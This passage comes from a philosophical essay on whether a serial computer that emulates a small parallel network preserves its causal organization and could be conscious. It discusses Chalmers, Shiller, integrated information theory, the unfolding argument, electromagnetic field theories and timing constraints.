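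A condition on causal flow follows from this picture. In an organism, some internal states act directly on boundary states, and some boundary states act directly on the world. A von Neumann computer can store numbers for all these states and update them correctly, but the numbers sit in memory and a separate processor updates them, so the simulated internal states never act directly on the simulated boundary. Moving the values into memory inside the processor would not help, because other parts of the processor would still have to carry each influence. By this condition, a simulation matches the organism's pattern of computation but not its pattern of physical causation.

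The difference may seem arbitrary on its own, but a defender can give it more weight by asking whether the system could be detached and connected to something else. A brain in a vat could in principle go back into a body without any internal change, and so could a brain made of silicon neurons. But if one computer simulates both a brain and its surroundings, no piece of hardware is the brain. Someone could copy the program to a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind.

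Unit B, one of the three units, gives a small example of this test. It is a device with two input wires, one output wire and an AND circuit. An engineer could unplug it and install it in another network, where it would respond to its inputs in the same way. Moving the emulator's cell for B would transfer only a stored 0 or 1, because the AND circuit is in the processor and the rule is in the program.

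However, detachment is a weaker test than the condition it is meant to support. If one computer simulates only the brain and another simulates its surroundings, an engineer can unplug the first and connect it to a robot without changing its internal hardware. The brain as a whole is then detachable, although every influence within it still passes through the processor. The test therefore supports an objection to a brain and a world sharing a processor, but not to neurons sharing one. Extending the objection to neurons would mean requiring each neuron to be detachable, and it is less obvious why a conscious system should need parts that could work elsewhere.

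### Functional integrity

Shiller's version of the complaint concerns the parts themselves. He calls a system causally integrated to the extent that the material underlying each part is responsible for what that part does. Neurons release chemicals that directly affect their neighbours, without any outside force having to manage them. Some neural circuits may depend heavily on control from elsewhere, but he doubts that this is typical. Stored values, by contrast, do nothing until a processor acts on them. Dung and Kersten, summarizing Shiller's 2024 paper, compare this to the difference between a bomb, whose effects come from its own chemistry, and a book, whose effects depend on how its readers respond.

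Memory cells are less passive than the comparison with books suggests. When the processor selects a cell, the cell's circuit changes the voltage on a wire, and this change sets the register. The cell for A therefore acts physically on the processor. Chalmers is describing this kind of interaction when he says that circuits and voltages in a computer "push each other around" much as neurons and activations do. A unit in the parallel network also needs a signal before it acts, since it changes only when the clock pulses.

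The charge of passivity is stronger when it concerns how a cell changes. Unit B contains the circuit that computes its next state, while the cell for B only stores whatever value the processor sends. One could reply that the part corresponding to B also includes the registers, the arithmetic unit and the relevant instructions, which together with the cell do compute B's next state. But A and C need the same registers and arithmetic unit, so the three parts would overlap. This would violate another possible constraint that Shiller mentions, separateness, under which no piece of material may help determine the states of two parts. The emulator's parts can therefore be separate or causally integrated, but not both.

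This is a real difference from the parallel network, and no choice of double buffering removes it. How much it matters is less clear. Shiller warns that requiring separateness might exclude human brains, because nobody knows which divisions of a brain matter for consciousness, and the relevant ones may overlap. He also describes himself as somewhat ambivalent about most of his proposed constraints, and finds the case for each of them weak if it rests on integrity alone.

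Shiller's related idea of contrast concerns whether one can recognize a system's structure without following its detailed workings. Someone who opened the stopped network could trace its six wires, but in the stopped emulator they would find rows of similar cells and would have to decode the program to learn which cells stood for units and which units affected which. That information is physically present in the addresses in the six loading instructions, but recovering it takes a long chain of reasoning. Shiller compares the state of a brain to that of an army, which is partly visible in satellite pictures, and the state of a computer to that of a corporation, which one learns by cross-checking paperwork. This difference matters to an investigator, but it is less clear why it should matter to the system itself, since wires and addresses both determine what affects what while the machines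 are running.

### Replacement links and mediated signals

Chalmers can answer all these critics by pointing out that his list of permitted changes includes replacing links. A digital telephone line resembles the emulator's bus more closely than his telephone exchange does, because it can carry many calls by sending a small sample of each in turn. The callers share the line, so a break cuts off all of them, but each still speaks to the right person. If a shared line can preserve who is talking to whom, the emulator's bus can preserve which unit affects which.

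The comparison covers the bus but not the arithmetic unit, which performs the network units' computations as well as carrying their signals. Someone could therefore accept a shared bus between three units with their own circuits and still reject the serial emulator.

A second reply is that signals in a brain pass through intermediaries too. At a typical synapse, an electrical pulse causes one neuron to release a chemical. The chemical crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the next neuron, and the resulting flow of charge changes that neuron's voltage. The effect Shiller calls direct is direct only if we leave out these steps. This answers the complaint about longer paths, because if a chain of intermediate events destroyed causal organization, brains would lack it too.

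It is a weaker answer to the complaint about sharing, because each synapse has its own gap. The brain does have some shared routes. Hormones travel in the blood, and some signalling chemicals spread through the fluid around neurons and affect many of them. But the brain also has an enormous number of separate connections, whereas the emulator has none between its units.

The remaining reply relies on the definition of a CSA. Its transitions rule out missing dependences, because a machine in which A had no effect on B would get some rows of the table wrong. They also rule out extra dependences among the units, at least as far as these affect the next state. But they allow extra machinery, because the definition requires a region for each unit and does not specify what lies between the regions. Two regions may be connected by a wire or through a bus and an arithmetic unit. If Chalmers is right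 that a CSA captures causal topology completely, the difference between wires and mediated dependence is not part of causal topology. To reject this conclusion, the critic has to deny that a CSA captures causal topology completely, and pointing out the bus again does not support that denial, since the definition already permits one.

### Interventions and physical processes

The two sides may disagree because they have different ideas of causation. On an interventionist account, A is a cause of B if changing A would change B under at least some settings of the other variables, provided the means of changing A can affect B only through A. A is a direct cause, relative to a chosen set of variables, if changing A still changes B when all the other variables in the set are held fixed.

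If the variables are the units' states at successive steps, A is a direct cause of B in both machines. With C held at 1, switching A on switches B on at the next step. Adding a variable for the contents of register 1 just after the processor loads A in microstep 2 makes A an indirect cause in the emulator, because holding that variable fixed blocks A's influence. Adding a variable for the signal on the wire from A to B does the same in the network. An interventionist therefore has no reason to call the network's causation direct and the emulator's indirect, except that people usually describe the network in less detail.

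Setting register 1 to 1 just after the processor loads A in microstep 2 makes B take the value of C. The other units still get their usual next states, because microstep 3 loads A again. Fixing the signal on the network's wire from A to B at 1 has the same effect. Each of the six register contents in the table corresponds in this way to one of the six wires. The state of a register at a particular moment, rather than any lasting part of the emulator, plays the role of a particular wire.

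This finer correspondence depends on the program. A compiler that saved time by loading each unit's value only once would leave three values in registers instead of six, and each would feed two computations. Changing one of these values would then be like changing the signal on a wire before it forks.

Lasting interventions give a different result. If someone holds register 1 at 1 throughout a sweep, every result written to it becomes 1, and the machine reaches 111 from any starting state. No change to a single wire can do that in the network. The interventionist account does not favour either kind of intervention. Brief stimulation and lasting damage are both fair tests of a brain. The account therefore supports Chalmers on what depends on what, but a critic can still ask which dependences can be permanently altered one at a time.

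Changing an address in one of the program's loading instructions also changes how B responds to A, so by interventionist standards the instruction is one of the causes of B's next state. The position of a wire in the network is a cause in the same sense, since moving the wire's end from A to C would also change how B responds to A. The emulator differs from the network because an ordinary write to memory can change an instruction, so a program could alter its own dependences while it ran. The emulator's program never does this, and if it did, it would stop following the network's table.

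A process account of causation also requires a continuous physical process that runs from cause to effect and carries something, such as energy or charge. An unbroken chain of this kind connects the memory cells for A and B. The cell for A changes the voltage on the bus, that voltage sets the register, and so on to the cell for B, with a pause while the result is held in B\*. The power supply provides most of the energy for these changes, but the same is true in the network, where the signal from A controls B's circuit without powering it.

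The two machines differ in how their processes are arranged. In the network, six processes meet in pairs at three places, one in each unit, while in the emulator six processes meet in pairs at one place, the arithmetic unit, at three different times. The emulator also has extra contacts, because the voltage that stands for A's value reaches everything attached to the bus, even though only the register takes it in. An interventionist ignores these contacts because they make no difference to any unit, but on a process account they are real physical connections.

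The critic's case is therefore strongest on a process account of causation. But functionalists cannot demand that the processes be of the same kind, because then a silicon chip could never replace a neuron. They could only demand that the processes be arranged in the same way. That demand is coherent and would distinguish the network from the emulator, but it would also go beyond causal topology as Chalmers defines it.

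### What a stricter definition would have to add

A stricter definition could not forbid all intermediaries, because brains would then fail to meet it. It could forbid any two dependences from sharing a part, but it would need two exceptions for the parallel network to pass. The first is for parts that belong to a unit at the end of both dependences, such as B's AND circuit, through which A and C both influence B. The second is for parts that carry no information about the units' states, such as the clock, on which all six dependences rely. The second exception also covers the emulator's counter. Neither exception covers the bus, the registers or the arithmetic unit, because they carry the values of all three units and belong to none of them.

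This rule gives the critic's verdict on both machines without mentioning serial processors, so it is at least not an ad hoc list of excluded hardware. It would also exclude neuromorphic cores that use one circuit for many neurons, and even a chip that gave each neuron its own circuit but sent spikes as addressed messages over a shared network. That makes it stricter than Shiller's position, which, as Dung and Kersten report it, leaves open that advances in neuromorphic hardware might satisfy his constraints.

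Dung and Kersten argue that additions of this kind face a dilemma. If they are general conditions on computing, they are too strict, because they exclude laptops, which any adequate account of computing must include. If they apply only to the computations behind consciousness, they are ad hoc, because anyone who grants that the right computation is enough for consciousness has no reason to set special conditions for implementing it. Dung and Kersten compare this to setting different conditions for wood and concrete to count as making up a house.

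The first half of the dilemma is weaker against the rule about sharing than against a rule that excludes computers altogether. A critic can agree that the emulator computes and implements its own program of 18 instructions, and deny only that it also implements the network's organization. Nothing about laptops in general refutes this view, although it conflicts with engineers' practice of saying that a laptop is running a neural network.

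Dung and Kersten prefer a mechanistic account, on which a system computes through the organized activity of its parts. To test whether a part contributes, one checks whether interfering with it changes what the whole does, and whether interfering with the whole changes what the part does. The emulator's bus passes this test, because a fault on it disrupts the sweep and starting a sweep sends signals along it. So the critic is right that the bus is a working part of the emulator's mechanism and not just background. But Dung and Kersten do not require the parts to act by their own intrinsic powers. They accept that even books and their readers could implement a computation, if their organization matched that of a more ordinary mechanism.

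A better way for the critic to avoid the second half of the dilemma is to treat the rule about sharing as what Shiller calls an enrichment. Enrichments add to what the organization itself specifies, whereas constraints limit how one may divide a system into parts. The organization of the three-unit network would then include, in addition to its twelve basic claims, the claim that its six dependences run through separate channels. The emulator would lack this organization for the same reason that PQR lacks the organization of ABC, so the critic would not need a special standard of implementation for conscious systems.

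Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, take a similar view of requirements about parallelism and control flow (the order in which a machine carries out its instructions). Such requirements fit the spirit of computational functionalism, since they need only a richer idea of a computational process, though they depart from its letter because standard definitions of an algorithm leave out the machine's architecture. Campero and colleagues think these requirements would rule out conscious digital machines only if engineers found them unusually hard to satisfy. They class integrated information theory's objection separately, as one about physical causation, because under that theory the processor's mediation counts against a simulation at every level of description.

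Stating the added rule as an enrichment makes it coherent, but does not explain why a mind should need separate channels. The need to avoid triviality is not a reason, since the emulator is nothing like a rock or a watch and switch, and milder conditions already exclude those. Intuitions about passive memory give some reason, but Dung and Kersten point out that these intuitions vary between people, and that someone who rejects computational theories of consciousness can explain them just as well. Anyone who accepts a theory that ties experience to physical causal powers would have a principled reason to adopt the rule.

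The rule would also apply to brains. Signals that reach many neurons through blood or the surrounding fluid use a shared channel that carries information, so they would not count towards the brain's organization, however much they affected what its neurons did. A critic could accept that result as part of a general view about minds, but to make an exception for blood and fluid and not for a bus, they would need to identify some further difference between them.

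## The verdict of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory gives critics a reason they had lacked for caring whether influences run through separate channels. Its supporters identify a system's experience with the structure of its causal power over itself, and routing every influence through one processor changes that structure. They can also calculate a result for a particular machine, and for ordinary computers the result is negative. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that the theory's principles prove that present-day computers would not share our experience, even if they could do everything we do.

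The theory starts from five features that Tononi and Boly find in every experience. Each experience exists for itself and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They turn each feature into a requirement on physical causes. Because experience is unitary, for example, its physical basis must have causal power as a whole that it would lose if divided into parts.

### How the calculation works

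The calculation begins by putting the system into every possible state and recording what follows. For the three-unit network, this gives the table of eight transitions. The network is a standard example in this literature. In 2014, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi used the same OR, AND and XOR units, with the same wiring, to explain version 3.0 of the theory.

The next step is to work out how far the present state narrows down the past and the future. If the network is now in state 100, its previous state must have been 001 or 110, two of the eight possible states. Its next state must be 001.

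One then cuts wires, by replacing their signals with random ones, and measures how much of this constraint disappears. With random signals on both wires into C, C comes on only half the time, and the probability of going from 100 to 001 falls from 1 to 1/2. With random signals on both wires into B, B stays off three-quarters of the time, so the probability falls only to 3/4. The next state therefore depends less on the wires into B than on those into C. The full calculation does the same for the past and searches all the ways of dividing the system for the one that removes the least constraint, adjusting for the number of wires cut. If some division removes none, the system is not a unified whole by this measure.

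In version 4.0 of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues call the loss at the weakest point φs, or system integrated information. They calculate it for every group of units. The group with the highest value is a complex, and no group that overlaps it can be one. In one of their examples, a network of six units has a φs of 0.15, but four of those units have a φs of 0.27 by themselves. Those four form the complex, even though all six behave as an integrated system.

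A second quantity, Φ, measures how much causal structure a complex has. It sums the contributions of the complex's subsets of units and of the overlaps among their causes and effects. Chandaria and colleagues explain that its unit, the ibit, differs from the ordinary bit and that one cannot add the values of independent systems. Values from different versions of the theory are not comparable either. The three-unit network in state 100 has a Φ of 1.92 in version 3.0, which defined Φ as the structure lost at the weakest division.

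### A computer that simulates four units

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) applies the theory to a small network and a computer that simulates it. The network, PQRS, has four on-off units. The computer is made of similar units, so the same analysis works for both systems.

| | PQRS | Computer |
|---|---|---|
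| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of PQRS | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | Yes | No, its φs is 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | No more than 6 ibits in any complex |

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works. Four data units, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation. Program and instruction registers hold the transition table of PQRS. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the current state with the table to obtain the next state. Buffer units hold this result until a clock lets the data units change. The data units keep their old values for eight updates and then take on the new ones, so they go through the same sequence of states as PQRS for as long as the machine runs.

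The researchers also replaced PQRS with WXYZ, another four-unit network with a very different causal structure. WXYZ follows Rule 110, under which the next state of each cell in a row depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Once reprogrammed, the computer simulated WXYZ just as accurately, but the computer's own complexes remained small and simple. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer could simulate any network but would still have the features that break it up. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a physical computer would probably break into many parts in this way whatever software it ran.

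The computer uses the joint state of P, Q, R and S to select the next state from a table, as the emulator with a full cache does, instead of calculating each unit in turn. The result therefore shows that a computer can have low Φ without making its simulated units take turns on an arithmetic circuit, but it does not show how taking turns affects Φ.

Marshall and colleagues call the computer and PQRS functionally equivalent because they have the same inputs and outputs. Chandaria and colleagues reply that the two use different algorithms, so a computational functionalist need not expect them to have the same experience. This reply is less useful to Chalmers, because the computer appears to implement the same CSA as PQRS. It has a separate data unit for each unit of PQRS, and its table gives the right successor for every state, provided the data units are read once every eight updates, with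 the clock at a fixed position and the program in place. Chalmers could still object that the table uses the joint state of all four units even where a unit's rule depends on only some of them. Otherwise he has to reject the theory's standard, because it assigns very different values of Φ to two systems with the same CSA.

### Taking turns and one-way influence

The double-buffered emulator gives a clearer test of updating cells one at a time. Suppose its six cells and its counter are the basic units, and one microstep is one update. In microstep 1, the machine computes A\* from B and C, while every other cell keeps its value. A\* doesn't affect B or C in return, so one could cut every connection from A\* to the other cells without changing anything in that microstep.

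The same is true of the other five microsteps, because each changes only one cell. Two cells never affect each other within a single microstep, so any group of two or more cells has a φs of zero. Adding the counter to the group does not change this, because the cells never affect it. In the parallel network, by contrast, each unit affects both of the others at every pulse. At this level of detail, updating the cells one at a time is enough to prevent them from forming an integrated system, even if the processor computes every final state correctly.

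But a network whose units work in parallel can still have a low Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units that all update together. In one, influence runs mostly in a single direction, and Φ is 0.48 ibits. In the other, the units form a lattice with many connections in both directions, and Φ is 11,452 ibits. Neither network has a serial processor, so the difference comes from their wiring and connection strengths.

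The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cortex, but people can be conscious without it. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the cerebellum's many separate modules, in which signals run mostly one way. These modules work at the same time, so on this account parallel activity alone does not produce consciousness.

One-way connections also explain part of the result for the 117-unit computer. A clock that drives the rest of a machine but receives no input from it is enough to give the whole machine a φs of zero. Counting the parallel network's clock as one of its units would also give the four units together a φs of zero, although A, B and C could still form a complex. The zero for the whole computer is therefore less important than the low values of the groups that exclude the clock.

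### Larger units and longer steps

A defender of the emulator can object that microsteps are the wrong level of analysis. If the theory allowed a whole sweep to count as a single update of the main cells, the emulator and the network would have the same Φ.

The theory does allow some groupings of this kind. In *Black-boxing and cause–effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) treat groups of small elements as black boxes. They ignore what happens inside each box and consider only its inputs and outputs, which may be several updates apart. They found that a system of black boxes can have a higher Φ than the elements inside them, because the boxes can share inputs and outputs that the separate elements do not. Without some such rule, the theory could not treat a neuron, which contains an enormous number of molecules, as a single unit.

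Marshall and colleagues nevertheless deny that grouping recovers the structure of PQRS in the computer. In later versions of the theory, a large unit must have causal power that is intrinsic, specific, unitary and definite. They think components that lack these properties cannot form an integrated whole. They say that the groups in the computer that meet this condition do not correspond to the parts of the simulation, and that bottlenecks, the central parts through which many influences pass, prevent the computer from forming a complex with high Φ.

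In the emulator, the natural box for A contains A and A\*. A\* affects A when the machine copies the new value, but A never affects A\*, because the rule for A uses only B and C. The influence inside the box runs one way, so the box does not appear to be unitary. The arithmetic unit is also a problem, because boxes cannot overlap and it can therefore belong to only one of the three boxes. If it belongs to none, the influences between the boxes pass through something outside the system, and the system's causal power is no longer wholly its own. The earlier complaint about a shared bus and processor therefore affects the calculation.

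The condition on large units could also count against parallel hardware. Engineers often build a clocked storage circuit from two smaller circuits called latches. The first takes in a new value while the second keeps the old one, and then the second copies the first. This is double buffering within a single unit, and the second latch does not affect the first. If A, B and C were built this way, each might fail the same test as the box containing A and A\*. The published value of 1.92 depends on treating the three units as elementary, so we cannot infer from it the Φ of a real chip with the same circuit diagram.

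*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* raises a more general objection. Even from a system's own perspective, a unit could be a mathematical combination of several hardware variables rather than a piece of hardware or a group of pieces, and such combinations might describe the system's organization better than its transistors do. Supporters of the theory have a reason to resist this, because unlimited translation made causal abstraction trivial. But they then need to show that their own limit on units picks out what matters for experience. The calculation cannot show this, because it requires choosing the permissible units first.

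### Unfolded networks

The best-known objection to the theory is *The unfolding argument*, which also applies to other theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure. It relies on a result from the theory of computation that for any network with feedback, a network without feedback can produce the same outputs from the same inputs over a given period.

One can unfold the three-unit network by building a new layer of three units for each step. Each layer receives signals only from the layer before. Following the network from 010 for four steps takes five layers, or 15 units. The first layer starts at 010 and all the others at 000. After one pulse the second layer is in 101, after another the third is in 111, and so on. The other layers stay at 000, because 000 leads to 000. A lamp that comes on whenever the C unit in any layer is on gives the same display as a lamp attached to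 C in the original network.

Influence in the unfolded network runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so its φs is zero. Yet unfolding a person's brain in this way would not change the person's reports or behaviour. Scientists studying consciousness rely on these, and experiments based on them could not show that the original was conscious and the unfolded copy was not. On this argument, causal structure theories are either false or unscientific. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that if removing a mechanism leaves a system's responses unchanged, that mechanism cannot be necessary to explain the data about consciousness.

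*What we are is more than what we do* replies that two systems can behave the same way but have different causal structures, so functional criteria are not enough to decide whether a system is conscious. This position is consistent, but it does not explain how anyone could find evidence for the theory. Marshall and colleagues address this by proposing to test the theory in healthy adults, whose consciousness is not in doubt, and then extend it to machines.

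Marshall and colleagues cite a clinical test in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the complexity of its electrical response. This complexity distinguishes conscious from unconscious people in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. Marshall and colleagues say that integrated information theory predicted this, though they acknowledge that proponents of many newer theories now claim to explain it as well.

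The theory also predicts that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire, but stop contributing if someone disables them. Campero and colleagues also note that inactive elements count in the theory. This prediction would help distinguish the theory from one based only on neural activity, but not from Chalmers's account, because disabling a silent neuron also makes some of his strong conditionals false. Experiments on ordinary brains also cannot compare separate connections with a shared processor, since no ordinary brain has one. Evidence from humans can therefore make the theory more credible without testing this extension to computers.

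Chalmers cannot simply adopt the unfolding argument, because he too denies that the same behaviour guarantees the same mind. If theories of consciousness may use only outward behaviour as evidence, his requirement of fine-grained organization faces the same objection as integrated information theory. He can appeal instead to the fading and dancing qualia arguments, but these are thought experiments and do not test that requirement.

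### Conscious grids and excluded systems

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in 2014 that the theory counts too many systems as conscious. He described simple devices that could have a higher Φ than a human brain if built large enough, including some that do little more than apply an error-correcting code to their input. Critics still repeat his example of a flat grid of simple logic gates, as in *Fixed Buckets Can’t (Phenomenally) Bind*. If the gates are XOR gates connected to their neighbours, the grid's Φ increases without limit as it grows, although the grid does nothing anyone would call intelligent.

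Tononi accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious. He suggested that its experience might resemble seeing a blank wall, which seems to involve little thought but includes a sense of extended space. Supporters of the theory connect this sense with grid-like wiring at the back of the cortex. Aaronson thought the result refuted the theory, because a theory of consciousness should at least agree with us about clear cases. Tononi thought a theory that explains the clear human cases could correct our intuitions about grids.

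The dispute about grids matters for serial emulation because the same formula assigns almost no integrated information to a computer that simulates a person and a very large amount to a grid that cannot hold a conversation. Someone who finds the result for the grid absurd has less reason to accept the result for the computer. But refuting the formula would not by itself show that the computer is conscious, because another theory could also require a particular physical structure for consciousness.

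Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, argues that nothing justifies the exclusion rule, under which only the group with the highest value counts, and that integrated information is not sufficient for consciousness. He also constructs a rival theory from a trivial property of conscious systems and argues that it explains the evidence equally well. If he is right about the exclusion rule, a network running on a computer might have its own mind alongside the small complexes in the hardware. A defender of the emulator would still have to show that the network's units are real units, but a stronger complex at a finer level would no longer rule them out.

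Tononi and Boly derive the exclusion rule from the definite borders of experience. Someone looking at a room sees the whole visual field and does not have a second experience of only the left half. This observation is plausible, but it does not clearly establish the rule. A person's experience could have definite borders even if a smaller group of neurons in the same brain had a separate experience. The person would not notice that second experience, so introspection cannot rule it out.

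Exclusion can also make a complex change size suddenly. If the four-unit group in the earlier example has a φs of 0.27 and a small change raises the value for all six units from 0.26 to 0.28, the complex grows from four units to six. Merging demons in Chalmers's series could cause similar jumps, because each merger removes connections between neurons. The theory proposes a fundamental law with such jumps, so a supporter can reject the step of the fading argument that rules out a sudden loss of experience. The supporter must still accept the dancing argument's result, a large change in experience that the person never reports. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) raises this kind of objection using variations on gradual neuron replacement.

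### Machines without a bottleneck

The theory does not require neurons, and *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense. Marshall and colleagues therefore limit their negative conclusion to conventional computers. They propose to model a neuromorphic computer, program it to reproduce a small target network, and compare the two causal structures. The computer might have almost no integrated structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulation, or a rich structure that matches the target.

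The calculation is difficult because a system of 117 on-off units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ states, and one must also search through its possible groups and divisions. Bottlenecks in the conventional computer allowed the researchers to take shortcuts. For machines without them, Marshall and colleagues plan to develop approximations and test them on networks small enough for an exact calculation.

They describe neuromorphic architectures as lacking bottlenecks, but chips whose neurons take turns on a shared circuit do have them. BrainScaleS, a platform that Marshall and colleagues suggest for such simulations, is a better candidate because its model neurons have their own analogue circuits. Even there, neurons may share the routes that carry their signals, and the analysis would have to include those routes too.

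Marshall and colleagues want to add randomness to both the target and the neuromorphic computer. In the latest version of the theory, a system needs some indeterminism to have alternative states from its own point of view. PQRS and the three-unit network are deterministic, so their values may have to change if this requirement remains. A perfectly reliable parallel network could then have little or no integrated information for a reason unrelated to serial processing.

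## Whether parts of a mind must act at the same time

According to integrated information theory, the emulator's cells do not form a unified whole, partly because only one of them changes in each microstep. People who reject the theory may still share the worry. Someone who watches a red ball bounce and hears it hit the floor has a single experience of colour, movement and sound, and it is natural to suppose that the processes producing these must happen at the same time. A serial emulator would instead compute the units involved in seeing red, then those involved in hearing the thud, then billions of others.

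### Three demands about time

The requirement that parts of a mind act at the same time could mean that the states behind an experience must exist at the same time, that they must change at the same time, or that the whole process must maintain a certain speed. A machine can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

The double-buffered emulator meets the requirement that all the states belonging to one step exist together, because at every moment either its main cells or its starred cells hold a complete state of the network. Nehaniv's network without a fixed update order can fail this requirement, even if every unit has its own circuit, because those states may never all exist at once.

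The emulator doesn't meet the requirement for joint updating, because it changes one cell at a time. The version that swaps two sets of cells comes closer, since the whole new state becomes current when the flag flips. But the flip doesn't change any unit's cell, and by then the processor has already computed the new values one after another.

Whether the emulator is fast enough depends on the size of the network. Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ units with 10³ inputs each, and the processor needs one operation per input. A sweep then takes 10¹⁴ operations. At 10⁹ operations a second, that is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The following table assumes each sweep represents a thousandth of a second in the brain.

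| Operations per second | Time per sweep | Time for one second of brain activity | Distance light travels during one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 28 hours | 3.2 years | 30 cm |
| 10¹² | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 0.3 mm |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 3 nm |

The last column matters because no signal can travel faster than light. To keep up with the brain, a processor that finished each operation before starting the next would have to fetch its values from within 3 nanometres, about a dozen atoms in a row, and 10¹¹ memory cells do not fit in that space. Even if each neuron fired once a second and the program did work only for neurons that fired, the limit would rise only to 3 micrometres, which is still less than the width of a typical neuron's cell body.

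On these assumptions, no strictly serial machine could emulate a whole human brain at normal speed. Supercomputers reach 10¹⁷ operations a second only by running many processors at once. A serial machine could emulate a small network at normal speed, since a processor that performs 10⁹ operations a second can update 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each in a millisecond.

### Unity and electromagnetic fields

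The brain processes colour, shape and motion in different regions, yet a person sees one object. How this happens is known as the binding problem. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain’s EM field*, argues that a unified experience needs a physically unified basis, and that ordinary computation cannot provide one. The output of an AND gate depends on both inputs, but a single output bit cannot encode them both, and the inputs may have changed by the time it appears. A program that recognizes faces may already be receiving the next photograph when it outputs the name of the person in the last one. No physical state at any one time then corresponds to everything the program has combined. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* makes the same point about a computer that forecasts rain.

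McFadden thinks an electromagnetic field is different because its strength and direction at any point depend on all the charges around it. He proposes that consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field, which neurons produce when they fire and which can influence whether other neurons fire. He estimates that one neuron's field reaches at most about 200 others, so neurons have to fire in synchrony to have a wider effect. He therefore predicts that awareness will correlate more with synchronized firing than with the rate of firing.

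McFadden cites a study of monkeys that had learned to pull a lever when a red dot disappeared. In two early visual areas, slow fluctuations in the local electric field correlated with what the monkeys perceived, but neuron firing did not. This is evidence that synchrony matters in brains, but weaker evidence that the field itself is conscious, because signals that arrive together also have a stronger effect through ordinary synapses. *Consciousness in the Brain*, a review of current theories, concludes that field theories generally have much less direct experimental support than the established ones.

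Even if the theory is true, it does not favour the parallel network over its emulation. McFadden says that chains of neurons, like logic gates, integrate information only in time, and he predicts that no computer that works solely through matter will be conscious, whatever its architecture or speed. On his view, neither three units joined by wires nor the serial machine would be conscious. One of his complaints about gates does not apply to the emulator. After microstep 3, its memory holds the three old values alongside the three new ones, so the inputs are still there when the outputs appear. He would presumably still deny that six separate cells are unified, in which case coexistence is not his actual requirement.

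It is also doubtful that fields integrate information in the way McFadden's argument requires. A change in a field spreads at the speed of light, so the field on one side of a brain reflects charges on the other side as they were about half a nanosecond earlier. At any one point and instant, the field has only a strength and a direction, which cannot encode what billions of neurons are doing. McFadden compares the field to a Wi-Fi signal that people can pick up anywhere within range, but a phone has to receive that signal over a long period to download a film. His objection to the gate's single output bit therefore also applies to any single point in the field.

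A supporter can say that experience belongs to a whole region of the field. The information is then in many places again, and the supporter must explain why that region forms one experience and where it ends, since McFadden says that the universe has only one electromagnetic field. He answers that a neuron's influence fades quickly with distance. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, treat the limits of experience as a separate problem that any solution to the binding problem must also address. They suggest that the field's topology, the features of its shape that survive stretching, could supply the boundaries.

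Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, raise the binding problem for information processing in general. A visual system could process a scene's "pixels" as many separate experiences and still do everything it does now, so its function does not seem to explain why there is only one experience. A functionalist can answer that contents belong to one experience when they jointly control what happens next, as A and C jointly control B. The emulator preserves that joint control. Someone who thinks felt unity is more than joint control will reject this answer, but their objection applies equally to a parallel network.

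### Slicing a computer in two

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, imagine a computer made of water pipes. A stream stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past the cup. With enough water gates, the computer could run any program, including one that a computational theory counts as conscious. They then imagine sliding a thin sheet lengthwise through every pipe and gate, dividing each stream into a front half and a back half. Two computers now run the same program with no more water than before, and dye added to one never reaches the other.

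If every running copy of the program has its own experience, inserting the sheet turns one conscious subject into two, and removing it turns them back into one. If identical computations share a single experience, the sheet changes nothing at first. But if someone then disturbed one half slightly, the theorist would have to say when a second experience begins. If it begins with the smallest difference or at some threshold, a trivial change still creates a mind. If it develops gradually, the theorist has to make sense of a fraction of an experience.

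The two halves work at exactly the same time, separated only by the thickness of the sheet. If they are nonetheless two subjects, acting simultaneously and close together is not enough to make a system one mind. A functionalist can reply that the relevant difference is that the sheet stops the halves from interacting. The puzzle gives no reason to prefer parallel machines, because a sheet could divide a serial machine lengthwise too. But it is awkward for Chalmers, because he rejects sudden jumps in experience in his fading qualia argument. If someone lowers the sheet one pipe at a time, Chalmers has to say when the second subject appears.

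### Signals that take time

Human brains do not meet a requirement of strict simultaneity. The philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that no single place in the brain brings everything together to form an experience. Neurons are slow, so the events behind a single perception can be spread over several hundred milliseconds. The brain also processes sound 30 to 40 milliseconds faster than light. If a ball bounces right beside someone, their brain therefore responds to the thud before the sight, but they usually notice no gap. In many tasks, when two stimuli are about 50 milliseconds apart, people can only guess which came first.

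An experienced moment also seems to last for some time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) cites William James's comparison of the present to a saddle, with some breadth from which we look backwards and forwards, rather than a knife-edge. One can therefore replace strict simultaneity with the looser requirement that the relevant events fall within the same short period. In 50 milliseconds, a processor that performs 10⁹ operations a second can update 50,000 units with 1,000 inputs each once. A serial emulation of a network that size would meet the looser requirement, so the objection to emulating larger networks is that the processor is too slow.

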